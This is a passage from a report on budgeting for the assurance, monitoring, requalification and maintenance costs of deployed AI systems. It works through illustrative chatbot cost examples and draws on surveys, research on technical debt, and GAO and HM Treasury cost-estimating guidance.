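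Gartner reports a similar association. The organisations most satisfied with their AI results spend about 30% more on data management, governance and talent, relative to AI technology, than the least satisfied. Governance is only one of the three items, so their higher satisfaction could come entirely from better data or better staff.

Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) reports answers from April 2026 on the "percentage of total AI investment that companies should spend on AI safety", excluding infrastructure. Among 1,000 members of the public, all of whom used AI or had some interest in it, 59% chose more than 5%, as did 56% of about 100 investors. Among 105 corporate leaders, 54% thought up to 5% was appropriate, but the sample is too small to establish that most corporate leaders think so. These answers don't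 show what companies actually spend.

A fixed percentage is also a poor test of whether spending is adequate. The chatbot in the monitoring section needs about $372,000 a year for its model judge, its reviewers and its weekly accuracy check, slightly more than it costs to produce the answers. A budget of 5% of the total would pay for a tenth of that. By contrast, a company that uses AI to summarise 200 internal meetings a day may be right to budget nothing for formal monitoring. If each wrong summary wastes a dollar of somebody's time, a fall in accuracy of three percentage points adds six wrong summaries a day, which cost about $2,200 a year. A weekly accuracy check would cost almost $100,000 a year, and even a quarterly one would cost $7,660.

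Low recorded spending can also reflect how a company divides its budget. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* found that chief information officers were notably more likely than other respondents to report that AI funding came from existing IT budgets. The sample was 306 senior executives in 38 countries, according to Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026*. If a company's security team already tests all its software, it may test a new chatbot too. The chatbot's own budget will then show no security spending, even though the company is paying for the testing.

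Many organisations that publish surveys on AI spending also sell something that would help with the problem they describe. DataRobot (2025), which sells an AI platform with governance tools, promoted a survey by the research firm IDC. In that survey, organisations that had used generative AI in production for at least a year were twice as likely to call an "end-to-end enterprise AI platform" critical to their goals, though some of them may already have bought one. A sponsor's interest can affect which questions a survey includes, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

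| Survey | Sample | What the result measures | What the publisher sells | Does it isolate assurance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mavvrik, 2025 | 372 companies | Accuracy of AI cost forecasts | Cost-management software | No |
| Mavvrik, 2026 | 396 organisations | Forecasts and surprise costs | Cost-management software | No |
| Gartner, 2026 | 1,303 respondents | Knowledge of AI spending | Research and advice | No |
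| Harness, 2026 | 700 engineering staff | Who is responsible for AI spending | Software for engineering teams | No |
| Verdantix, 2026 | 306 executives | Source of AI funding | Research and advice | No |
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 500 organisations | Investment in responsible AI | Consulting | Partly, within a wider category |
| Just Capital, 2026 | 105 corporate leaders, plus investors and the public | What companies should spend on safety | Data on companies' conduct | Yes, but as an opinion |

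Individual failures are better evidence that some organisations spend too little. New York City's business chatbot, whose foundations cost nearly $600,000, gave illegal advice. Having specialists review 500 test answers, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, would have cost $25,000, about 4% of the cost of the foundations. The review would probably have been worth the money if the questions had covered common subjects such as tips. The city may have paid for a similar test that missed the problem, in which case it needed a better test rather than a larger budget.

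The third claim is therefore plausible for systems that advise many people on matters where mistakes are expensive, but nobody has shown that organisations in general spend too little. An audit body could investigate the claim by choosing 50 deployed systems at random, having people check 383 answers from each, and estimating what the errors cost users. At $5 an answer, the checks would cost about $96,000. The audit body could then compare the likely savings from better checks with the price of those checks. It would also need to know what each organisation already spends on assurance, which for many systems would mean asking staff to start logging their hours.

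## Why might budgets leave assurance costs out?

Planners may leave assurance out of a budget because they don't foresee the work or because they gain little by paying for it. Engineers at Google have described how a small change to a machine-learning system can require wide retesting, but they did not estimate the cost. Much of the evidence on incentives comes from other areas, such as IT projects, bank fraud and disaster planning.

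### How a small change leads to wide retesting

Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain. Several of the causes they describe can affect one system at once.

Suppose a benefits office has a model that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the risk of an error, and staff check the claims that score above 70. One input is the claimant's type of job, which comes from another team's software. That team improves its software so that it correctly labels more people as self-employed. The model learned from the old labels, including their mistakes, so the better labels can make its scores worse. Sculley and colleagues call this kind of input an unstable data dependency.

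The office retrains the model on the new labels. Training sets the weights of all the inputs together, so the model may now rely less on income and more on past errors. Scores can therefore change even for claimants whose data haven't changed. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The office has to test every group of claimants and check whether 70 is still the right cut-off.

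The payments team has been using the scores to decide which claims to pay immediately, and the call centre to decide which callers to answer first. Neither told the model's owners, which makes them "undeclared consumers" of its output. If the office finds out about these uses, it has to test the resulting decisions too.

The last problem is a feedback loop. Staff check only claims that score above 70, so the office finds errors only among those. Retraining and testing the model on these results won't reveal errors in low-scoring claims, so the office also needs to check a random sample of those. Feedback loops can also form between systems. On a shopping page, for instance, a program that picks products and another that picks reviews can affect each other through users' clicks.

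The table uses invented sample sizes and a cost of $5 per case.

| What the office tests | Reason | Cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed claimants | Their job labels changed | 400 | $2,000 |
| Four other groups of claimants | Entanglement | 1,600 | $8,000 |
| Payment and call-centre decisions | Undeclared consumers | 800 | $4,000 |
| Random claims with low scores | Feedback loop | 800 | $4,000 |
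| Total | | 3,600 | $18,000 |

A planner who expected to test only the self-employed claimants would budget a ninth of the total. If the labels changed four times a year, the budget would be $64,000 a year too low.

The office could avoid some of this work. Access controls would show who uses the scores, and a frozen copy of the old job labels would let the office choose when to switch. But the frozen labels would go out of date, and somebody would have to maintain both versions.

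Sculley and colleagues argue from experience at Google and do not measure maintenance costs. The only sum of money in their paper is the $465 million that a trading firm lost in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code, and that is a loss from failure rather than a maintenance cost. They also suggest that at most 5% of the code in a mature system might be machine-learning code, but this figure does not measure cost.

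### What engineers say about the work

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) proposes 28 tests covering data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and a full point for running it automatically. Its final score is its lowest total in the four areas, so thorough data tests can't make up for poor monitoring.

Among 36 Google teams interviewed about how they test their machine learning systems, no test was used by more than 80%. Many teams had run into problems because a model received different input values in live use than in training, yet the test for this mismatch was among the least common. Some teams did not monitor their systems because they expected the engineers of a larger connected system to notice any faults. Those engineers could easily miss a small system's errors among those of their own system, and the cost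 of looking for them then appears in neither team's budget.

Teams may have made little use of some tests for reasons other than spending too little. Teams that worked only with images or audio thought many of the data tests did not apply to them. Many teams tried new models on a small share of traffic first because their release software made it easy, but one team without such software found the process so painful that it vowed never to repeat it.

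For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran models in fields such as finance, advertising and driverless cars. At one company, three people met every week to go through failed predictions. If each meeting lasted an hour, that would take 156 staff hours a year. Six engineers described on-call rotas, in which one person at a time is responsible for a model's faults. If the person on call spent ten hours a week on them, the rota would take 520 hours a year, or $31,200 at $60 an hour. Ten engineers described a shared queue of bugs, which was often too long for staff to clear in time.

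Some of this work was only loosely planned. One engineer did tedious jobs for other teams to build goodwill, and these jobs weren't always part of the company's plans. None of the 18 interviewees reported a scientific method for deciding how often to retrain. One team started a new round as soon as the last finished, every three to four hours. Shankar and colleagues recruited partly through online groups for people who maintain models, and they did not measure hours, so it is unclear from the interviews how much of this work a typical budget omits.

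### Shortcuts that developers admit

Developers sometimes admit to a shortcut in a code comment, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt and use software to count such comments. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared three kinds of project, with 159 of each.

| Type of project | Comments that admit a shortcut | Median time to the first one | Share later removed |
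|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.95% | 492 days | 49.1% |
| Other machine learning | 4.10% | 204 days | 53.9% |
| No machine learning | 3.23% | 1,005 days | 55.8% |

An earlier study by Bhatia and colleagues found about twice as much admitted debt in machine-learning projects as in other software, but here the ratio is only 1.27. Even that ratio may be unreliable. The researchers read 377 of the flagged comments from language-model projects and found that 44% were not admissions of debt. If the same error rate held for all the flagged comments from those projects, their rate would fall from 3.95% to about 2.2%. The researchers did not check comments from the other kinds of project in this sample, so the differences in the table could partly reflect errors in the detection software.

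Of the 143 classifiable comments, 25 concerned workarounds for other organisations' software or updates that had to wait for it. A deployer can't easily schedule such work, because its timing depends on somebody else's release. Early shortcuts also tend to stay. Developers removed about half of all admitted shortcuts in language-model projects, but only 4.2% of those that were the first in their file.

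*PromptDebt* (Aljohani and Do, 2025) found a lower rate, 1.77% of 340,840 comments, in code collected in January 2024. The two studies chose files and cleaned comments differently, so the difference in rates doesn't show that debt has grown. Of 998 sampled comments in which developers admitted a shortcut, 66 concerned prompts, more than any other issue specific to language models, and 21 concerned token use or model prices.

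These counts are a poor measure of cost, since a five-minute correction and a month-long rebuild each count as one comment. Most of the evidence also comes from public code. According to *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), developers in industry are less likely to admit debt, because of company guidelines and concern for their careers. A planned study, *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026), will test whether admitted debt correlates with higher energy use in five agent frameworks. A positive result would link debt to one running cost, though not to staff time.

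### Debt in agent systems

Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, separate the debt itself from the recurring cost of keeping an agent's behaviour within acceptable limits. They call this cost the "Stochastic Tax", because agents behave partly at random, and suggest tracking it for each workflow:

Cost per completed task = (evaluation + monitoring + retries + escalation to staff + requalification + delays + tokens + security) ÷ number of completed tasks

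Debt can raise this cost, but some of it would remain in a well-designed system. One of the authors saw an insurance workflow in which separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another, so a change to one could mean retesting the whole chain. Suppose each agent changes four times a year and costs $2,000 to test. Testing the 12 changes would cost $24,000 if the agents were independent, but $72,000 if each change meant testing all three. With 100,000 completed tasks a year, the cost per task would be 72 cents instead of 24. A better design could save the extra 48 cents, but the deployer would still have to budget for the other 24.

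A team using the formula has to avoid counting the cost of retries twice, because retries also use tokens. The token cost may also include ordinary use unrelated to assurance.

Neither this paper nor *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) measures what debt costs in agent systems. Tukur and colleagues work out what form 31 known types of AI debt could take when agents share memory, use tools and pass work to one another. A planner could use their list to look for missing costs, but not to tell which ones are large.

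### Does the record on software maintenance apply to AI?

Maintenance has long taken a large share of software budgets. *Characteristics of Application Software Maintenance* (Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins, 1978) surveyed 69 organisations and found that maintenance took about half of programming staff's time. GAO has repeatedly reported that US federal agencies spend about 80% of their IT budgets on operating and maintaining existing systems.

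These shares cover much more than assurance. In the 1978 survey, about 60% of maintenance work was improvement, such as adding features users had asked for, and only about 17% was fixing faults. The federal figure includes the cost of running the systems. Both shares measure an organisation's spending on systems of many ages in a given period, not the cost of one system from design to retirement.

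Maintenance's share of a single system's total cost depends on how long the system stays in use. If it costs $1 million to build and $200,000 a year to maintain, maintenance is 50% of the total after five years and 67% after ten. Renting a language model can raise the share by making the system cheaper to build. If the same system cost $250,000 to build and still $200,000 a year to maintain, maintenance would be 80% of the five-year total.

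The older surveys therefore give good reason to expect large costs after launch, but a deployer can't use 50% or 80% as its assurance budget. AI also adds work that those surveys didn't measure, such as requalifying a system when a vendor retires its model and reviewing more answers as use grows.

### Budgets that end at launch

A project team's budget often covers the work up to launch, while another part of the organisation pays for upkeep. The UK government's *State of Digital Government Review* (2025), which concerns government technology in general rather than AI, found that public funding favours new programmes over running and maintaining existing systems. Owens and colleagues' interviewees described a similar gap in responsibility in hospitals once an AI system was in use.

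This division can discourage a team from spending money that would reduce later costs. Suppose a project could spend $20,000 on automated tests that would save the maintenance team $5,000 every three months. The tests would pay for themselves in a year, but the project's budget would show only the $20,000 cost. A manager who has to launch within budget has a reason to leave the tests out.

Upkeep can also depend on one person whose time nobody has budgeted for. Breck and colleagues give the example of an engineer who retrains a model by hand once or twice a year. If the engineer leaves, even carefully written instructions may be out of date by the time a successor needs them.

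### Optimistic plans

People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when similar work has taken longer before. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports that students predicted they would finish their theses in about 34 days on average, but took about 56.

Cost overruns in IT projects are less uniform. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 projects and found an average overrun of 27%. One project in six went over budget by 200% on average. If both figures are simple averages, the other five in six came in about 8% under budget on average. This pattern fits plans that ignored an unlikely but expensive problem better than it fits general optimism, which would make most projects overrun.

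Assurance may go over budget because the planner made an honest mistake, or because a manager competing for money gave a low figure to win approval. The overrun alone doesn't show whether the low figure was deliberate.

### Failures that never happen

A successful check may leave little evidence that it was worth the money. If a test stops a faulty chatbot from going live, no user complains and nobody knows how much harm the chatbot would have done. Staff who repair a public failure, by contrast, can point to what they fixed.

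The clearest evidence that people undervalue prevention comes from politics. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Managers see more of their organisation's work than voters see of disaster planning, so this bias may be weaker in companies.

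Breck and colleagues say that technical debt is hard to prioritise because it is hard to quantify, and they designed their score partly to give teams a visible measure of progress. A manager may also have good reason to doubt the value of a check. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that data monitoring helped explain a fall in performance afterwards but probably could not have prevented it.

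### Harm that falls on other people

An organisation has less reason to pay for assurance when somebody else bears the loss. In the example from the monitoring section, checking a chatbot quarterly instead of weekly saved about $92,000 a year but cost users about $190,000 more each time accuracy fell by three points. If this happens once a year and the deployer bears a tenth of the users' extra loss through complaints and compensation, quarterly checks save the deployer about $92,000 and cost it about $19,000. The deployer would therefore spend less by checking quarterly, even though weekly checks would be cheaper for the deployer and its users combined.

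Bank fraud suggests that organisations protect their customers less carefully when they aren't liable for losses, though they don't always spend less. In *Why Information Security Is Hard*, Anderson (2001) compared disputes over cash machines in the United States and Britain. American banks generally had to refund a customer unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could more easily refuse by insisting that their systems were secure. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which Anderson attributes to carelessness encouraged by the lack of liability. An organisation that can pass its losses to others may therefore spend its assurance budget badly, as well as setting it too low.

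Participants in the NIST workshops on monitoring said AI developers and deployers lacked requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people. Small losses spread over many people are also easy to miss. If a chatbot costs each of 10,000 claimants $10, the total is $100,000, but few may think $10 is worth complaining about.

### What NIST heard about cost and incentives

Participants also told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. They were particularly concerned about long agent tasks and human review. They saw two remedies, making monitoring cheaper or persuading companies to pay more for it. One participant said that suppliers needed their customers' support to build monitoring, because customers otherwise had no incentive to pay for it as an extra feature.

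Participants also described obstacles besides money, including difficulty hiring experts and a lack of incentives to report incidents. One participant said an organisation could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. Rao and colleagues also reviewed literature in which indirect costs, such as human labour, were described as hard to attribute to one system.

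The findings draw on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025. Two were by invitation, one for 33 federal experts and one for 26 outside experts. The third had 157 participants, about 84 of whom described themselves as academic researchers, though people could choose more than one role. Two reviewers sorted the comments into themes. The quotations are near-verbatim because NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions.

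This method is better for listing problems than for estimating how common they are. The guide reports that "several" participants mentioned the cost of comprehensive monitoring, but not how many worked for organisations that had cut back because of it. The researchers also chose papers that described real monitoring or improved ways to measure AI systems, so those papers were unlikely to cover organisations that had decided not to monitor.

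## How can an organisation estimate the full cost before it deploys?

An organisation can estimate a system's lifecycle cost by listing each activity once, pricing it, and working out which costs grow with use. In the illustrative example below, assurance accounts for about 62% of a chatbot's three-year cost. If the chatbot handles a hundred times as many conversations, that share falls to about 9% or 41%, depending on whether the cost of incidents also grows.

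### The lifecycle cost equation

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, compare two ways of keeping an agent working after its model, tools or users change. In one, staff adjust the prompts and software around the model. In the other, they also train a small model to help control the agent. The cost of either, over several periods such as years, is:

Total cost = F + the sum over all periods of (M + G + O + N × c + E)

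| Term | What it covers | Example for a benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| F | Initial setup | Building the chatbot and its first set of tests |
| M | Labour for maintenance, labelling and review | Grading a sample of answers |
| G | Computing for training and for finding better settings | Trying out hundreds of prompts automatically |
| O | Fixed operation | A server that runs all day |
| N × c | Number of uses times the cost of each | Fees to the model's vendor |
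| E | Repairs and failures not counted elsewhere | Outside lawyers after an incident |

Each cost can appear under only one term. A deployer that pays a vendor per request shouldn't also add the cost of renting the processors, because the fee already covers it. If staff spend 40 days correcting wrong answers at $300 a day, the $12,000 belongs under either M or E, not both.

The last term combines incident response with the harm from failures, and that harm is not an assurance cost. The equation also has no term for retiring the system, so that cost has to go into the final year.

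Liu and colleagues advise comparing the costs of two options only if both meet the same requirements. In one of their tests, an agent made 171 attempts at web shopping tasks. Usage limits interrupted 132 attempts, and only 25 of the 171 gave a correct answer in the required format. At 10 cents per attempt, each usable answer would have cost 68 cents, almost seven times an estimate of 10 cents per answer. Liu and colleagues have not measured which of their two approaches is cheaper, and they give no typical values for the equation.

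### A three-year example

All the figures in this example are illustrative. The chatbot handles 2 million conversations a year, and the deployer rents the model.

| Item | Each year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Building the chatbot | | $500,000 |
| Running it, at 4 cents a conversation | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Initial evaluation and red-teaming | | $120,000 |
| Weekly human check of 383 cases | $99,580 | $298,740 |
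| Model judge on 10% of conversations, at 2 cents each | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Two requalifications | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| Assurance staff | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Incident response | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | | $1,950,740 |

The assurance costs, from the third row down, come to $1,210,740, or 62% of the total. The $150,000 pays for people who maintain the tests and investigate alerts. If they also grade the weekly sample, their grading hours are counted in two rows and have to be subtracted from one of them.

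At 200 million conversations a year, running the chatbot and judging its answers costs a hundred times as much, but the weekly human check costs the same.

| Three-year cost | 2 million a year | 200 million, incident cost fixed | 200 million, incident cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $0.50 million | $0.50 million | $0.50 million |
| Running | $0.24 million | $24.00 million | $24.00 million |
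| Assurance | $1.21 million | $2.40 million | $17.25 million |
| Total | $1.95 million | $26.90 million | $41.75 million |
| Assurance as a share of the total | 62% | 9% | 41% |

The cost of incidents is probably between the figures in the last two columns. Correcting a faulty prompt takes about the same time however many people use the chatbot, but finding and notifying affected users takes more work as their number grows.

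The 9% is also too low if people review what the model judge flags. Suppose the judge flags 1% of the conversations it checks and each review costs $5. Reviews would cost $10,000 a year at the lower volume, which the existing staff could absorb. At the higher volume they would cost $1 million a year, raising assurance from 9% to 18% of the total.

### Why percentage rules fail

In this example, three years of assurance would cost 242% of development cost at the lower volume and 480% or 3,450% at the higher one, so the common shortcut of budgeting a fixed percentage would be unreliable. At about 17% a year, the share in the European Commission's 2021 study of the AI Act, the annual budget would be about $86,000, which would not cover the weekly human check.

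A percentage rule can also cut the assurance budget when the need for assurance has not changed. If better tools let the team build the same chatbot for $250,000, the rule would halve the assurance budget, even though the chatbot would have as many users and could make as many mistakes.

Other rules give a cost as a share of the lifecycle total. *Cost Estimation of AI Workloads* (2024), from the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage cloud spending, states that training may account for 5% to 15% of a model's full lifecycle cost, but it gives no data to support the range. If the whole $500,000 in the example had been spent on training, the rule would hold only between about 13 million and 66 million conversations a year, assuming a fixed incident cost. Training would be 26% of the total at 2 million conversations and 2% at 200 million.

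A percentage can still be useful as a check if it comes from the organisation's own records of similar systems with similar traffic.

### Costs in later years

Analysts usually give less weight to money spent in the future, which they call discounting. The UK Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a rate of 3.5% a year in real terms for short-term public proposals. The analyst first removes general inflation, then divides a cost in year t by 1.035^t. For the chatbot with 2 million conversations, discounting lowers the total from $1.95 million to $1.86 million and assurance's share from 62% to 61%.

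Model prices are harder to budget for, because estimates of how fast they fall differ widely. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months.

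The price falls fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a given benchmark score. Two years later, it is falling by 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls five- to tenfold each year. It also cites estimates by Erol and colleagues of 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

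Vendors' posted prices have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected 21,024 posted prices and adjusted them for the models' abilities. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that did more for a similar price.

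These results are compatible because Roodman and Bye's figure applies to a buyer who always moves to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's covers posted prices across the market. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data included only 14 of the 87 models that mark the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, too few to test the 13-fold estimate.

For the smaller chatbot, the choice between these rates matters less than it seems. The table assumes that the price of running the chatbot and its judge falls at the stated rate and that wages stay the same in real terms.

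| Yearly fall in model prices | Running and judging, three years | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $252,000 | $1.95 million |
| 7%, for a deployer that keeps the same model | $235,000 | $1.93 million |
| 40% | $165,000 | $1.86 million |
| 13-fold | $91,000 | $1.79 million |

Even the 13-fold price fall lowers the total by only 8%, because most of the cost is staff time, and it raises assurance's share to 67%. At 200 million conversations a year with fixed incident costs, the same fall would cut the total from $26.9 million to $10.8 million, so a large deployer has far more reason to forecast prices carefully.

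A forecast shouldn't assume a smooth decline either. In Zhu's data, two months account for half of the adjusted fall, and there was no fall between January and July 2026.

### Do cheaper models reduce the bill?

A deployer has to change models to benefit from most of the fall in prices, and each change requires requalification, which costs $30,000 in the example. Moving to a model that costs a thirteenth as much saves about $77,500 a year, so an extra requalification pays for itself within five months. A second thirteenfold cut a year later would save only about $6,000 a year, so the deployer should wait to switch until it has to requalify the system for another reason.

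Cheaper models can also lead to more use. In the example, each conversation costs 4.2 cents for the model and judge, plus 2.5 cents for incident response if incident costs grow with traffic. A thirteenfold fall in model prices cuts the total cost per conversation from 6.7 cents to 2.8, but the saving disappears if the number of conversations rises to about 2.4 times the original. If it rises thirteenfold, the model and judge still cost $84,000 a year, while incident response rises from $50,000 to $650,000.

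The price cut could also lead the deployer to check more conversations. Judging all of them would now cost about $3,100 a year, less than the $4,000 the deployer used to pay to judge a tenth of them. But the judge would examine 1.8 million more conversations. If it flagged 1% of those, staff would have 18,000 more to review, which would cost $90,000 at $5 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many serious errors the reviews find.

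There is little direct evidence on which effect is larger. Overspending was widespread in McKinsey's survey while prices were falling. Use may have grown faster than prices fell, but the budgets could also have been too low from the start. A planner can allow for this uncertainty by forecasting price and use separately instead of applying one percentage to last year's bill.

### When to stop adding checks

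A deployer should spend more on a check only while each extra dollar is expected to prevent more than a dollar of loss. The total loss the check prevents is a poor guide to whether to spend more, because the first few rounds of checking may prevent most of it.

Suppose the smaller chatbot's accuracy falls by three percentage points once a year, at a random time, and each wrong answer costs a user $10. A fall that lasted a full year would cause 60,000 extra wrong answers, or $600,000 in losses. Each check costs $1,915 and has an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Staff repair the fault as soon as a check detects it. If nobody checks, the fall lasts until the end of the year.

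| Change in schedule | Added cost per year | Added loss prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| From no checks to quarterly | $7,660 | $187,500 |
| From quarterly to monthly | $15,320 | $75,000 |
| From monthly to weekly | $76,600 | $28,800 |

Under these assumptions, moving from monthly to weekly checks costs more than it saves, so the $99,580 in the three-year budget is too high. Weekly checks would be worthwhile if accuracy fell about three times a year, or if each wrong answer cost about $27. At 200 million conversations, the move would still cost $76,600 but would prevent about $2.9 million in losses.

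The exact stopping point comes from the same kind of trade-off as the retraining interval. With n checks a year, the average delay before detection is 0.75/n years, which is half the interval between checks plus an allowance for checks that miss the fall. The yearly cost of checks and losses is therefore:

1,915 × n + 450,000 ÷ n

The total cost is lowest when n, the number of checks a year, is √(450,000 ÷ 1,915), or about 15. At that point, one more check costs about as much as the loss it prevents. If the deployer counts only a tenth of users' losses, the formula gives about five checks a year.

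### Rare, severe failures

The rule works in this example because drops in accuracy happen often enough to count. It is much harder to apply to a failure that may never have happened. For instance, an extra safeguard might cost $100,000 a year and halve the chance of a $50 million failure.

| Yearly chance of failure without the safeguard | Expected loss prevented per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $250,000 |
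| 1 in 250 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2,500 |

The safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of a failure is above 1 in 250, but the deployer can't learn from its own records whether it is. A system with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would still have a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, compared with 99% for a system with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. The safeguard is worth buying only for the first system, yet a clean record is almost as likely for it as for the second.

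The rule of three from the section on evaluation implies that showing the yearly chance of failure is below 1 in 250 would take about 750 years of operation without a failure, or one year across 750 similar systems. If any of 2 million conversations a year could cause the failure, a yearly chance of 1 in 250 means one failure in 500 million conversations. Showing through testing that the rate is lower would take 1.5 billion failure-free conversations, which would cost $60 million at 4 cents each, before grading.

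The size of the loss is also uncertain. The safeguard would be worth buying only at probabilities above 1 in 25 if the failure cost $5 million, or above 1 in 2,500 if it cost $500 million.

A deployer can still calculate the threshold and ask people who know the system whether the true chance is likely to be higher. It can also treat some failures as unacceptable by setting mandatory requirements, as Liu and colleagues do, so that better writing, for example, can't make up for disclosing private information. The deployer then looks for the cheapest way to meet each requirement. Someone still has to decide how strict each requirement should be and what evidence is enough, which involves much the same judgement about rare events. It may be cheaper to limit the possible loss, for instance by not letting an agent approve payments above $1,000.

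### Official guidance on whole-life costs

Much of the US and UK guidance on cost estimates applies to AI, although it predates most deployed language models or covers other kinds of project. GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* defines a lifecycle cost estimate as covering all labour, material and other work from the first concept to disposal, whoever pays for it, so it would include the time of an expert lent free by another public body. GAO says IT systems typically cost a lot to operate and support compared with what they cost to develop, and that a budget estimate usually covers only the next few years. An accurate budget can therefore leave out a later change of model or the cost of shutting the system down.

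GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* sets out 12 steps. Estimators divide the work so that they don't omit or double-count anything, use records from comparable programmes, and vary one major assumption at a time. A separate group then makes an independent estimate. The military programme Maven estimated from records of its own past costs, but an organisation deploying its first chatbot has no such records and has to rely on a pilot or another organisation's figures.

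Varying one assumption at a time gives these totals for the smaller chatbot:

| Assumption | Low and high values | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per year | 1 million to 10 million | $1.82 million to $2.96 million |
| Incident response per year | $25,000 to $250,000 | $1.88 million to $2.55 million |
| Assurance staff per year | $100,000 to $250,000 | $1.80 million to $2.25 million |
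| Requalifications per year | 1 to 4 | $1.86 million to $2.13 million |

The total would be $1.5 million if all four assumptions took their low values and $4.0 million if all took their high values. More conversations can bring more incidents and more work for staff, so the assumptions are more likely to all be high at once than if they were independent. GAO therefore recommends a separate analysis of risk and uncertainty after this step.

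The UK government's *Cost estimating guidance*, written for major infrastructure projects, advises presenting the estimate as a range that narrows as the project develops. The first estimate for the chatbot would be $1.5 million to $4.0 million. A pilot that measured traffic and review times could narrow this range considerably, though it would probably be too short to show how often vendors retire models.

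Official methods also differ in whose costs they include. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), public bodies should weigh all the benefits, costs and risks that affect the wellbeing of people in the UK. Money that claimants lose through wrong answers would count in such an appraisal but not in GAO's lifecycle estimate, which covers only the cost of the programme itself. GAO leaves costs to society to a separate benefit-cost analysis. A deployer that used only the lifecycle estimate could not tell how many checks were worth paying for.

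The full GAO process requires a large team and may take many months, which would be excessive for a $2 million chatbot. One person can make a rough estimate in hours or days, but GAO warns against ever using such an estimate as a budget. For a small system, an organisation can reasonably start with a rough estimate, then use a pilot to replace the largest assumptions with measurements before asking for money. GAO also advises comparing the estimate with actual costs and explaining the differences, which requires staff to log the hours they spend on assurance from the start.
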